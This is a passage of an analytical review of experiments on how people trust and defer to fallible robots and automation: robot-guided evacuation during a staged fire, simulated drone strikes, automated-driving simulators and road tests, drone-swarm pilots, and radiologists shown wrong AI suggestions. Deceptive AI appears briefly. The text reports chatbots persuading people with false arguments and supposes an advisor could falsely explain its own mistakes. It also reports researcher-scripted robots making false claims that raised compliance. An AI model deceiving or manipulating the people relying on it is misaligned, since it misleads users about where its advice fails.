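Suppose the driver's navigation app picks the right route 95 percent of the time in nine-tenths of the city, but only 45 percent of the time in the remaining tenth, where its map is out of date. Overall it is right 90 percent of the time. The driver alone would be right 70 percent of the time anywhere. If she doesn't know where the map is bad, her best policy is to follow the app everywhere. If the app tells her after the closed bridge that its map of this district is old, she can use her own judgment there and follow the app elsewhere. She will then be right

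0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70 = 92.5 percent

of the time. The gain looks modest overall, but in the bad district her success rate rises from 45 to 70 percent. An apology for the wrong turn would have given her none of this.

The explanations in these experiments were rarely so specific. "My sensor was too weak" gives a cause but leaves out which explosives the sensor misses and on what kind of ground. A participant who believed it would know that the sensor could fail again, but not when. The explanation also has to be true, and users often can't check that. In the persuasion experiments, chatbots used false arguments to convince many people of false answers. An advisor that can do that could presumably also give a convincing but false account of its own mistakes.

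One safeguard is to give users evidence they can inspect. For tasks in which a robot supplies information, *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* recommends that the robot show a photo of the workspace, state how confident it is and let users verify the result. The photo lets users check the robot's account of what went wrong.

To find out whether an explanation helps in this way, researchers would have to measure reliance separately where the fault applies and where it doesn't. A single trust rating could miss the benefit. In Han and Ko's study of financial advice, for example, the explanation made almost no difference to final trust. People who heard it might still have learned which recommendations to question, but the study gave them no later decisions in which to show it.

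## Staged fires and simulated drone strikes

Most of the trust-repair experiments asked people to rate a robot that had failed, and little depended on whether they relied on it again. Engineers at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) tested what people do when the stakes seem higher. They had a robot guide people through a building, sometimes badly, and then staged a fire to see whether people would follow the robot out. Robinette, Li and colleagues published the results in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016).

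### Smoke in the corridor

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment with 42 volunteers, mostly college students, who did not know the real purpose of the research. A hidden researcher controlled a robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" as it led them to a conference room. The robot took some volunteers there directly, but with others it went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice before reaching the right one.

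In the conference room, participants completed a survey about robots and read a magazine article. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the corridor outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which now had red lights and white arms for pointing. It directed them to an exit at the back of the building. They could also leave through the doorway they had come in by, which was marked with exit signs.

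All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, including the 13 who had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier. The researchers had expected those 13 to ignore it. Thirteen people are too few to show that everyone would follow such a robot. If one person in five would refuse, there would still be about a 5 percent chance that all 13 would follow it.

Everyone who had seen the robot perform well also followed it, so the experiment could not show whether the error had reduced trust, only that any loss of trust was too small to change where people went. Following the robot may well have been reasonable rather than overreliant, because it pointed to a real exit while the familiar way out led through a corridor full of smoke.

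### Worse failures, fewer people

The other 16 volunteers took part in exploratory follow-ups with more serious failures. For several, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter told them it had broken down. In another version, the robot made its mistake during the emergency, pointing to a dark room with furniture in the way and no visible exit.

Robinette gave the overall count in Bioscience Technology's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016). Of the 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left through the marked exit. Since all 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, 11 of the 16 in the follow-ups must have too. Wagner, Robinette and Howard's later *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (2018) differs by one person. It reports that 27 of the 29 people who saw any failure followed the robot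 or stood by it, which leaves two who did neither.

The 16 participants were split among several kinds of failure, so only a handful experienced each version. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute, participants began to question the robot's directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. Even then, some headed for the dark room, and most people in that version did not leave the way they had come in. An error in the current advice may reduce reliance more than an earlier one, but the groups were too small to measure the difference.

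### The same robot on a screen

The results of the staged fire surprised the researchers because their own computer simulations had suggested that people lose trust quickly. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes two of these simulated experiments. The researchers had first submitted them for publication a year before the staged fire results appeared. People recruited online had to find their way out of a virtual maze and could choose to have a robot guide them. The robot either went straight to the exit, made a long detour or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight. Participants then chose again whether to use the robot in a second maze.

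In one experiment, participants could earn a $1 bonus for getting out quickly. In the other, they had to imagine an emergency that they would survive only if they found the exit in time. The table shows how many of the participants who used the robot in the first maze chose it again.

| Incentive | After good guidance | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus | 25 of 30 (83%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| "Survival" | 29 of 30 (97%) | 31 of 60 (52%) |

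The failure lowered use of the robot by 13 percentage points (not a significant difference) when people played for a bonus and by 45 points when they played for survival. In both experiments, far fewer people said they trusted the robot after it failed. Many of those who used it again were curious or thought a poor guide was better than none.

Even in the survival version, about half of the participants chose to use the robot again after it had failed. They had read that roughly half of people survived without a robot, so going alone was not an obviously better choice. Their choices did not differ significantly between robots that had taken a detour and robots that had never reached the exit.

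A third simulation resembled the staged fire more closely. Wagner and colleagues describe the staged fire as an attempt to recreate this type of experiment in a real building. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2016), a robot led online participants through a virtual office to a meeting room, either directly or by a detour through another room. A message then announced a fire alarm and gave them 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, but participants could also see a sign for another exit about equally far away.

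Of the 56 people whose robot had taken the direct route, 71 percent followed the robot, compared with 24 percent of the 58 whose robot had taken the detour. Participants had noticed the difference in performance, since 98 percent of the first group and 36 percent of the second said the robot had done a good job of guiding them to the room.

In six more groups, the robot took the detour and then displayed a speech bubble, which was empty in one group. An apology or a promise immediately after the detour did not significantly increase the share of people who followed the robot. Displaying the same messages during the emergency did significantly increase it, to nearly the share who followed the efficient robot. The claim "This exit is closer" also increased the share, although the robot's exit was no closer than the marked one.

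The paper concludes that timing decides whether a repair message works. The evidence is good for promises, which did significantly better during the emergency than right after the detour, but the difference was not significant for apologies. The researchers excluded people who couldn't identify the robot's message afterwards, so the results apply only to people who paid attention to it.

### What differed besides realism

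Sample size can't explain the contrast with the staged fire. If only 24 percent of people would follow a robot that had got lost, the chance of 13 followers in a row would be less than one in a hundred million. But the two experiments differed in many other ways:

| | Office simulation | Staged fire |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | On a screen | In the corridor |
| Participants | Online workers, 32 years old on average | Mostly college students |
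| Number who saw poor guidance and no repair message | 58 | 13 in the main experiment |
| Time pressure | A visible 30-second countdown | Smoke and an alarm |
| Alternative to the robot | A marked exit in view | A marked doorway, reached through a smoky corridor |
| Instructions for the emergency | "You may choose ANY path you wish" | None, because the emergency was a surprise |
| Task between the guidance and the alarm | Judging how well the robot had guided them | A survey about robots and a magazine article |

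The robot's physical presence is a more likely explanation than time pressure alone, because the simulation also had plenty of time pressure. Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment by Bainbridge and others in which people threw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when the robot gave the instruction over video.

The experimenters' authority may also have influenced the volunteers. They had already followed the robot once as part of the study, so they may have assumed that the researchers wanted them to follow it again. The Georgia Tech Research Institute suggests that the robot itself became an authority figure. The online instructions, by contrast, said that participants could take any route and that their pay did not depend on their choice.

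People sometimes defer to robots when no experimenter is in sight. Wagner and colleagues describe a study in which a robot stood outside a locked dormitory and asked passers-by to let it in. Fifteen people thought it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them let it in anyway. Their behaviour is hard to describe as trust, which suggests that doing what a robot asks isn't good evidence of trusting it.

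The other ways out that participants could see could explain much of the contrast by themselves. Suppose a participant thinks the robot's exit is safe with probability *p* and the other way out is safe with probability *q*. If she only wants to get out, she should follow the robot when *p* is greater than *q*. The same loss of trust can therefore lead to different behaviour. As an invented example, let *p* be 90 percent for a robot that guided her well and 60 percent for one that got lost. In the simulated office, where she can see an exit sign and no smoke, *q* might be 80 percent, so she would follow the good guide and reject the bad one. In the smoky corridor, *q* might be 50 percent, so she would follow both.

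This rule assumes that people compare the two exits, and many participants in the staged fire apparently didn't. In the survey afterwards, many said they had not noticed the exit sign and had concentrated almost entirely on the robot. Wagner and colleagues define trust in a way that requires a choice, so they doubt whether these people trusted the robot at all. When asked, 81 percent of participants agreed that following the robot meant they trusted it, but Wagner and colleagues are sceptical because participants may have inferred this from what they had just done.

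### Whether participants felt safe

Participants may have followed the robot because they assumed that nothing could happen to them. Ethical rules prevent researchers from putting volunteers in real danger, and Wagner and colleagues report that several participants dismissed the danger as part of the experiment. Others had seen and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. Someone who believes that the building is safe will see both exits as equally good and no risk in following a poor guide.

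Participants followed the robot whether or not they said the experiment had seemed realistic, which is some evidence against this explanation. But almost everyone followed it, so a difference between the two groups would have been hard to detect.

The online simulations are better evidence against this objection. People sitting at a computer were in no danger, yet most of them rejected the robot that had taken a detour through the office, so feeling safe is not enough to make people follow a bad guide. However, the online participants had a reason to choose the better exit, because the instructions said they would survive the game only if they got out quickly. A volunteer in the staged fire who thought it was fake had nothing to gain by choosing the better exit, and it was easiest to go where the robot pointed.

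Wagner and colleagues also consider an almost opposite explanation, that stress makes people passive in an emergency and inclined to take the most obvious route. Both explanations could be right, but not for the same participant, because someone who feels safe has little reason to be stressed. Researchers could try to test the two explanations separately by recording heart rates in the corridor and comparing calm participants with frightened ones. They would need many more volunteers and a version of the experiment in which a fair number of people refuse to follow, such as the one with the dark room.

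### Crowds and virtual reality

The same research group has since studied evacuations with other people present. According to *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), the group's earlier simulations showed that people often follow the crowd even when a robot suggests another way. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) notes that evacuees tend to form crowds and follow them calmly. If so, volunteers in the staged fire may have followed the robot partly because there was nobody else to follow.

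Virtual reality could combine some of the immersion of the staged fire with the larger samples of the online experiments. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) describes a system the group was building for this purpose, because physical evacuation experiments are hard to run. A year later, the paper on evacuee behaviour still described virtual reality as work in progress. These papers describe a way to repeat the staged fire but do not show that its result holds in virtual reality.

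In a 2024 talk, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, Wagner said that people tend to overtrust robots and rely on them when they shouldn't. Among the evacuation experiments, the staged fire is the main support for this claim. Most people in the office simulation stopped following a robot after a single detour, as did about half in the survival maze.

### A robot's advice on a missile strike

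Wagner later helped test deference in a scenario where a wrong decision would kill someone else. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants controlled the missiles of a simulated military drone and had to destroy enemy targets while sparing civilian ones. To make them take this seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation caused by a drone strike. They also explained that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so never firing would also cause harm.

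In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

A robot then agreed or disagreed with the answer. In its introduction, it had said that it could process such images but might make mistakes, and that the final decisions were up to the participant. In fact, it could not process the images, and it disagreed in half of the trials regardless of whether the answer was correct. Participants answered again, and the robot commented on their new answer before they decided whether to fire.

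The first experiment took place in a laboratory with students, who worked with either a life-sized humanoid robot or a projection of it on a screen. The second took place online with older participants.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Average age | 21 | 42 |
| Correct before advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Changed their answer after disagreement | 58.3% | 67.3% |
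| Changed their answer after agreement | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Fired or withdrew against their first answer after disagreement | 61.9% | 66.7% |

These switch rates are well above chance. Participants' average confidence in their first answers was about 55 in both experiments. About 22 percent of people with that level of confidence would change their answer by chance, according to the formula Jones and colleagues used for their chatbot experiments.

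The fall in accuracy of roughly 20 percentage points applies only to trials where the robot disagreed. When it agreed, almost nobody changed their answer, so accuracy should have stayed about the same. Across all 12 trials, average accuracy therefore fell from about 72 to 63 percent in the laboratory and from 65 to 53 percent online. The students would still have done better by ignoring the robot. They were usually right, so when the robot contradicted them at random, it was right only 28 percent of the time.

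The laboratory figures also show that the students resisted some of the bad advice. If their first answers were equally accurate whether the robot then agreed or disagreed, the switch rate and final accuracy imply that students gave up 53 percent of their correct answers and 72 percent of their wrong ones when the robot contradicted them. These rates give a relative self-reliance of 47 percent and a relative AI reliance of 72 percent.

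The same calculation for the online experiment implies that people gave up 70 percent of their correct answers and 62 percent of their wrong ones. This conflicts with Holbrook and colleagues' report that in both experiments people were more likely to change wrong answers than correct ones. The published averages for the online experiment may not all describe the same set of trials.

### Whether the robot's body mattered

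Students changed their answers about as often with the projected robot as with the physical one. This weakens the idea that people followed the robot in the staged fire because it was physically present, but doesn't rule it out. A robot that stands in a corridor and points to an exit may influence people differently from one that comments on photographs. With fewer than 70 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a small effect.

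The online experiment compared the humanoid with two simpler machines, and again the differences were small. When the machine disagreed with them, people changed their answers in 67.9 percent of cases with the humanoid, 68.9 percent with a talking machine that had no human features, and 65.1 percent with a machine that gave its judgments only as text. The first two put participants under some social pressure, for example by thanking them when they changed their minds. The text-only machine applied no such pressure but had almost as much influence.

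People were also slightly more deferential online than in the laboratory, whereas they had deferred more in the staged fire than in the simulated office. The online participants were older and did worse on the task before receiving any advice, so they had more reason to want help. The difference therefore doesn't show that an online setting increases deference.

Participants who considered the robot more intelligent changed their answers more often. Holbrook and colleagues take this as evidence that people deferred because they thought the robot was competent, not just to conform. But participants rated the robot after the task, so those who had followed it may have rated it more highly to justify their decisions. Participants in the staged fire may have done the same when they said they trusted their guide.

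### Errors that nobody could see

Participants never learned which targets had been enemies, so the experiment measures deference to unreliable advice rather than reliance after a visible error. At most, someone who clearly remembered a symbol could suspect that the robot was wrong. Participants did use their memory this way. In the laboratory, average confidence in the first answer was 66 among those who kept it after the robot disagreed and 49 among those who changed it.

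Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have recognised the robot as faulty because it disagreed with them half the time. Twelve trials were too few for that. Suppose a participant thinks that she is right 65 percent of the time and the robot 80 percent, and that their mistakes are unrelated. She should expect them to disagree in

0.65 × 0.20 + 0.35 × 0.80 = 41 percent

of trials, or about five out of 12. The actual number was six. She should also expect the robot to be right in 68 percent of their disagreements (0.28/0.41), so changing her answer would be sensible given what she believes. Her mistake is to think that the robot is good at the task, and nothing in the experiment would correct it. The online participants did believe something like this, since they rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9.

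Participants had little reason for this confidence, except that the robot had said it could process the images and had agreed with them in a practice trial. As in the chatbot experiments without feedback, people deferred to the machine by default, before they had clear evidence against it.

Participants seem to have taken the scenario seriously. They were less willing to change their answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round, which suggests some reluctance to kill even in a simulation. But nobody did the same task with harmless targets, so the experiment can't show whether the pictures of victims made people more or less careful.

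Holbrook and colleagues propose measures against overreliance, such as making people think before they see the advice. But their own participants had already looked at the photograph for as long as they liked and committed to an answer, and they still changed it in most cases where the advice disagreed. Holbrook and colleagues also suggest making advice available only on request, which would be a larger change to the procedure.

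Researchers could turn the task into a test of reliance after visible errors by revealing the correct answer after the first few trials. One group would see the robot make several mistakes, another would see it perform well, and both would then receive the same advice. Holbrook and colleagues left out such feedback because people making such decisions often don't know the outcome at the time. In a real drone campaign, even later feedback may be misleading. If the military presumes that the people it killed were combatants unless proven otherwise, it will count some of its errors as successes.

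## Driving and flight simulators: trust before, during and after a failure

In the staged fire, each volunteer made one important decision, a few minutes after the robot got lost. If their trust had fallen and recovered in those minutes, the experiment would not have detected it. In a driving simulator, researchers can measure the same person's trust before, during and after a failure.

### Three drives on the same motorway

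Ebinger and colleagues studied 40 drivers aged 19 to 52 who had little or no experience with automated cars. The simulated car had conditional (Level 3) automation, which means it steers and controls its speed by itself. The driver may do other things but has to take over when the car alerts the driver, and has to notice some failures that occur without an alert. Nobody told participants about the system's limits. They could watch YouTube on a tablet while the car drove, but they remained responsible for safety.

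Each participant made three drives of about 15 minutes along the same 33 kilometres of motorway.

| Drive | Conditions | Behaviour of the car |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Sunshine | Reliable throughout |
| High risk | Heavy rain, poor visibility, half of the participant's pay apparently at stake | Four slight swerves towards the lane marking |
| Failure | No added risk | Two strong swerves into the next lane, about 20 seconds each |

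The threat to their pay was not real, and everyone received the full amount. In the third drive, the car swerved early for half the participants (after about 4 and 9 kilometres) and late for the other half (after about 22 and 27).

A voice on the intercom asked participants eight times per drive to rate their trust in the system at that moment from 1 to 7. The simulator recorded each time they switched the automation off, and eye-tracking glasses recorded how much they looked at the tablet and at the road.

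### Whether drivers reacted to the risk or to the car

Participants trusted the car less in the high-risk drive, took over more often and spent less time looking at the video.

| | Low risk | High risk | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 | *t*(39) = 10.40 |
| Manual takeovers per drive | 1.32 | 3.32 | *t*(33) = 4.93 |
| Looking time spent on the tablet | 42.5% | 27.4% | *t*(32) = 5.76 |

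Each *t* value is a difference divided by its standard error, and all three differences are significant at *p* < .001. Ebinger and colleagues conclude that drivers respond appropriately to risk. Trust and reliance also changed in the same direction, which the researchers note has not always happened in earlier driving studies.

But the car also performed worse in the high-risk drive. Ebinger and colleagues define risk as a combination of how likely harm is and how severe it would be, and they added the slight swerves to make harm seem more likely. By that definition, an unreliable car is part of the risk. Testing whether higher stakes make people more careful requires separating the stakes from the car's reliability, because drivers might distrust a swerving car even in sunshine with their pay guaranteed.

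The timing of the ratings makes this problem worse. Participants rated their trust 10 and 90 seconds after each of four slight swerves, so the average of 3.77 describes trust shortly after a small mistake, not trust during a rainy drive in general. The swerves could also explain why drivers took over two more times per drive than in the low-risk condition. Taking over after half of the swerves would be enough to produce that difference.

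The low-risk drive always came first. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this order should have worked against their result, since people usually come to trust automation more as they use it. That is a reasonable answer to the problem of order, but it doesn't separate the effect of the swerves from the effects of the rain and the threat to participants' pay. To do that, some participants would have to drive a reliable car through rain and others a swerving car through sunshine, with the threat to pay varied independently.

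### Recovery without an apology

The third drive tested the effect of an obvious failure in otherwise ordinary conditions. Among the 20 drivers whose car swerved early, trust fell by an average of 31 percent after the first swerve. It began to recover significantly at the rating taken 10 seconds after the second swerve ended, and kept rising until the sixth of the eight ratings. Trust changed significantly across the eight ratings (*F*(3.79, 71.97) = 27.00, *p* < .001). The car didn't apologise or explain the failure, so renewed good performance was enough for trust to recover.

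Drivers also watched the road more after the failure and then returned to the video (*F*(5.24, 94.25) = 9.12, *p* < .001). By the end of the drive, they divided their attention about as they had at the start. Their monitoring fell about as quickly as it had risen, although Ebinger and colleagues had expected it to return to normal slowly, as trust did. The researchers can't say whether people's gaze adjusts faster than their trust, because they averaged the eye-tracking data over whole minutes, which could hide a gradual change.

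Ebinger and colleagues report that trust recovered fully, based on a comparison of the last rating with the first. But they also note that trust tends to rise during a drive without failures, so drivers whose last rating matches their first may still trust the car less than they would have without the failure. The late-failure group could help to estimate this gap, since those drivers spent about ten minutes in the car before it swerved. They compared how far trust fell in the two groups, but not how completely it recovered.

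As in the apology experiments, full recovery isn't obviously a good result. After the second early swerve, the car drove normally for about ten minutes, but nobody told the drivers that the fault was gone. By then they were watching the video about as much as before, although ten minutes without a swerve is weak evidence that the car is safe again. If it still swerved into the next lane at random once every ten minutes on average, which would be intolerable in a real car, the chance of seeing no swerves in ten minutes would be e^(−1), or 37 percent.

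Ebinger and colleagues are more worried about the period before trust recovers, when drivers go without the benefits of automation. They suggest helping drivers readjust their trust, for example with information displays, but this only helps if the system can detect that a fault was temporary.

Yu, Conway and colleagues, in *User Trust Dynamics*, also found that a system's failures affected trust more than its successes did. How obvious a failure is may also matter. Payre (2022), in *Understanding drivers' trust after software malfunctions and cyber intrusions of digital displays*, had 38 people ride in a simulated automated car that suffered two failures, a ransomware attack announced on a display and a silent loss of the turn signals. Trust fell more after the ransomware. But ransomware is also more alarming than a missing turn signal, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of visibility.

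### Why early failures looked worse in one study and late ones in another

Two older experiments with robots gave conflicting results on when a failure damages trust most. Desai, Medvedev and colleagues varied when a robot became less reliable and measured trust with a questionnaire afterwards (*Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, 2012). Late failures appeared to do more harm. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues asked people about their trust repeatedly during the task and added up the answers (*Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, 2013). Early failures did more harm by this measure.

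Both results could arise even if people react identically to early and late failures. In this invented example, two drivers each rate their trust at 6 until the car fails. Their ratings then drop to 4 and rise by half a point each time until they return to 6.

| Failure | Eight ratings in order | Sum | Last rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 6, 6, 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5, 6, 6 | 43 | 6 |
| Late | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 4, 4.5 | 44.5 | 4.5 |

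Asking about trust only at the end makes the late failure look worse, because the driver who had the early failure has had time to recover. Adding up all the ratings has the opposite effect, because the session ends before the driver who had the late failure has given most of the low ratings that would follow it. Ebinger and colleagues suspect that adding up ratings in this way affected the 2013 result. The 2013 paper criticises questionnaires given after the task, since people tend to give too much weight to the first and last things they experienced.

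Ebinger and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing the ratings just before and just after the failure. Trust fell by 30.9 percent after an early failure and by 34.6 percent after a late one, a difference that was not significant (*t*(35.19) = −0.50, *p* = .629). They used percentages because trust had risen by the time of the late failure, which left more room for it to fall. Equal percentages can therefore mean a somewhat larger drop in points after the late failure. For example, a fall of one third is 2 points from a rating of 6 but 1.5 points from a rating of 4.5.

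With 20 drivers in each group, the experiment could have detected only a large difference. The standard deviations were 27 and 21 percentage points, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly ±16 points around the observed difference of 4. Late failures could have lowered trust by as much as 19 points more than early ones, or as much as 12 points less.

The result also doesn't contradict *When Algorithms Err*, where early errors did more harm than late ones. Even the early-failure group had already spent half an hour in the simulated car when it first swerved, only eight minutes less than the late-failure group. Ebinger and colleagues told participants that each drive used a different version of the system, to make the third drive feel like a new start, but people may still have judged the new version by the first two drives. If so, under the Bayesian model of the driver and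 her app, so small a difference in experience should hardly matter.

### What a single choice would have missed

Ebinger and colleagues' repeated ratings show a large but temporary loss of trust, which they could not have found by asking drivers just once whether they wanted to use the car again. If they had asked only at the end, drivers who had experienced the early failure might have said yes as readily as before, and the failure would have seemed to have no effect. If they had asked only right after the swerve, many drivers might have said no, and one failure would have seemed enough to make people give up on automation.

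Repeated measurement also has drawbacks. Asking about trust 10 seconds after a swerve makes it fairly obvious what the researchers are studying, and participants may feel they ought to report a drop. The eye-tracking data are therefore an important check on the ratings, although the question may also affect those data by reminding drivers to look up from the video.

Ebinger and colleagues noticed that drivers had to pause the video by hand before or after they reacted to a swerve, which made responding more complicated. This makes takeovers harder to interpret, because a driver who is slow to take over may trust the car or may be looking for the pause button. The researchers recommend that videos pause automatically in such situations.

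### Fighter pilots and a drone that fell behind

When someone supervises several machines and one of them fails, they might lose trust in the others too. Researchers call this contagion or the "pull-down effect". Mator and Piper, in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, cite a 2009 study by Keller and Rice in which errors by unreliable parts of a system also lowered trust in the reliable ones.

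Lyons, Mator and colleagues tested whether this happens to experienced fighter pilots in *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*. According to Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, 13 active and retired pilots with experience in aircraft such as the F-16 and F-35 supervised four drones from a realistic cockpit simulator in each of six scenarios. All the drones worked perfectly in two scenarios, and one drone made an error in each of the other four scenarios.

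The error was mild. Mator and Piper report that the drone lagged behind in the flight formation and then corrected itself. If a pilot didn't report the problem within 20 seconds, an air battle manager told them about it over the headset, so every pilot knew which drone had failed. At the end of each scenario, the pilot chose one of the four drones to attack an important ground target, then rated their trust and how mentally demanding the task had been.

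One drone's errors did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the other three, but the unreliable drone increased their mental workload. The four drones were all of one type in some scenarios and two "Snakes" and two "Lions" in others, but this made no significant difference to the pilots' attitudes or choices.

The result agrees with the older experiments on automatic controllers that Lee and See reviewed. But the study had only 13 participants. With that many, a simple comparison of each pilot's ratings of reliable drones with and without a faulty one in the group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.85 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Lyons told Dolan that the findings need replication and that nobody should rely on a single study.

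The pilots' choice of a drone for the attack could not have shown a general loss of trust, because a pilot who had lost some confidence in all four drones still had to send one, and would sensibly pick one that had not failed. If pilots could also have attacked the target themselves or called off the strike, researchers could have seen whether the error reduced reliance on the whole group.

Lyons and colleagues' pilots also differed from the participants in earlier studies because they were experts and worked in an unusually realistic simulator. Since no students flew the same scenarios, the study can't show whether expertise or realism protected the pilots from contagion.

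Contagion can be reasonable when machines share a cause of failure. Two drones of the same type may run the same software, in which case an error by one is evidence about the other. A pilot who becomes a little more suspicious of the second "Snake" after the first one falls behind could therefore be reasoning well. Mator and Piper treat contagion as a bias and consider it ideal for operators to judge each machine by its own reliability, which is right if the machines fail independently. Researchers could test whether pilots make this distinction by telling some that the fault came from shared software and others that it came from a damaged part in one drone. Well-calibrated pilots should lose trust in the similar drones only in the first case.

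### From the simulator to the road

Researchers can study how drivers respond when they disagree with an automated car in ordinary traffic, though they can't make the car swerve into the next lane on a public motorway. Stapel, Gentner and Happee (2022), in *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*, had 30 people drive a Toyota Corolla on an 83-kilometre route near Delft and Rotterdam. The car controlled its own speed and helped to steer, but at Level 2 the driver has to keep watching the road and steering. Every 40 seconds, an experimenter in the back seat asked drivers how much they trusted the situation as a whole and, when the automation was in use, how much they trusted it.

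Drivers' steering conflicted with the steering support about three times a minute. Yet average trust did not change significantly between the questionnaires before and after the drive, and people who experienced more conflicts did not report significantly less trust. Most drivers had noticed that the system was imperfect, since they disagreed that it had always acted appropriately. Stapel and colleagues suggest that the conflicts may have been so frequent that a few more made no difference, or that they were too small to matter. Drivers could also easily overrule the steering support, so a conflict had little consequence for them.

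These findings show that drivers can see an automated system make frequent small mistakes without losing trust in it. They are compatible with the simulator results, because a small disagreement over steering is very different from a car leaving its lane for 20 seconds. The swerves in the simulated high-risk drive were also small, but those drivers were watching videos and relying on the car to steer.

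The road study also measured trust in the situation separately from trust in the automation, which Ebinger and colleagues' single question may have mixed up. Trust in the situation was slightly higher on a quiet motorway than on a busy one (84.9 against 82.1 percent of the scale), while trust in the automation did not differ significantly between types of road. In the simulator, participants were supposed to rate only the system, but some may have given a lower rating because they were worried about driving in heavy rain. The road study can't settle whether that happened, because light and heavy traffic differ much less than sunshine and a downpour.

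Drivers on the road also seemed ready to intervene, keeping a foot on or above the pedals for about two-thirds of the time that the car controlled its own speed. Stapel and colleagues think real driver-support systems may harm monitoring less than some simulator studies suggest. This may be partly because drivers still have to steer the Corolla, so the finding may not apply to a Level 3 car, in which the driver can watch videos. The drivers also wore sensors and had an experimenter behind them, which probably made them more attentive than usual.

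A measure that works in a simulator can be unreliable on the road. Drivers wore a small pressure sensor on one thumb and were asked to squeeze it whenever they felt at risk. The same research group had used the sensor successfully in a simulator, but on the road half of the drivers sometimes forgot to press it and half sometimes pressed it late. Only eight reported no difficulty. Stapel and colleagues suggest that real driving may have left drivers too little attention for the rating task.

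Physical signals were not a good substitute. Skin conductance rose on average when drivers felt at risk, but the rise stood out from normal variation in fewer than half of the events. A neural network that Stapel and colleagues trained on skin conductance, heart rate and pupil size could not reliably distinguish risky moments from ordinary ones. Foot position was also ambiguous, because drivers kept their feet further from the pedals on the busy motorway even though they trusted the situation less there. They always reached that motorway after the quiet one, so they may simply have wanted to sit more comfortably.

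Simulator studies usually include failures that nobody can overlook, but some dangers on a real road are easy to miss. On the quiet motorway, the Corolla's speed control reduced the number of times drivers came within 0.8 seconds of the car ahead from about 81 to 11 per hour. Across the whole study, drivers signalled risk in only about 3 percent of these close approaches. They probably perceived risk more often than that, since they often forgot to press the sensor. Still, if a fault made an automated car follow too closely, many drivers might not recognise it as an error and so would have no reason to trust the car less.

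## Doctors and software developers working with fallible AI

Many drivers might not recognise that an automated car is following too closely, because they have never learned to judge a safe distance. Radiologists should be better at noticing an AI's mistakes, because they spend years learning to find the same abnormalities on scans. Experiments with doctors test this by planting errors in the AI's advice. Usage records from a coding agent instead show how people supervise an AI in work they chose themselves.

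### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

Much of the newer medical work builds on an experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI, for each mammogram. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

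| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists chose the correct category more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was.

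The radiologists saw a suggestion for every mammogram, so the gap between the two columns combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. For example, if the inexperienced group would have rated 60 percent of mammograms correctly without suggestions, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. If they would have rated 40 percent correctly, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 40 points and wrong ones lowered it by 20.

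*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a study of chest X-rays, had the same radiologists read with and without AI to isolate the harm from AI errors. They missed 2.7 percent of abnormalities without AI, but between 20.7 and 33.0 percent when the AI wrongly reported no abnormality. False alarms rose from 51.4 percent without AI to between 80.5 and 86.0 percent when the AI wrongly reported an abnormality.

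AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which the median share of cancers that radiologists detected fell from 71 to 39 percent when the AI wrongly gave the all-clear. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. The radiologists may never have noticed some of these errors, because an all-clear can give them less reason to search.

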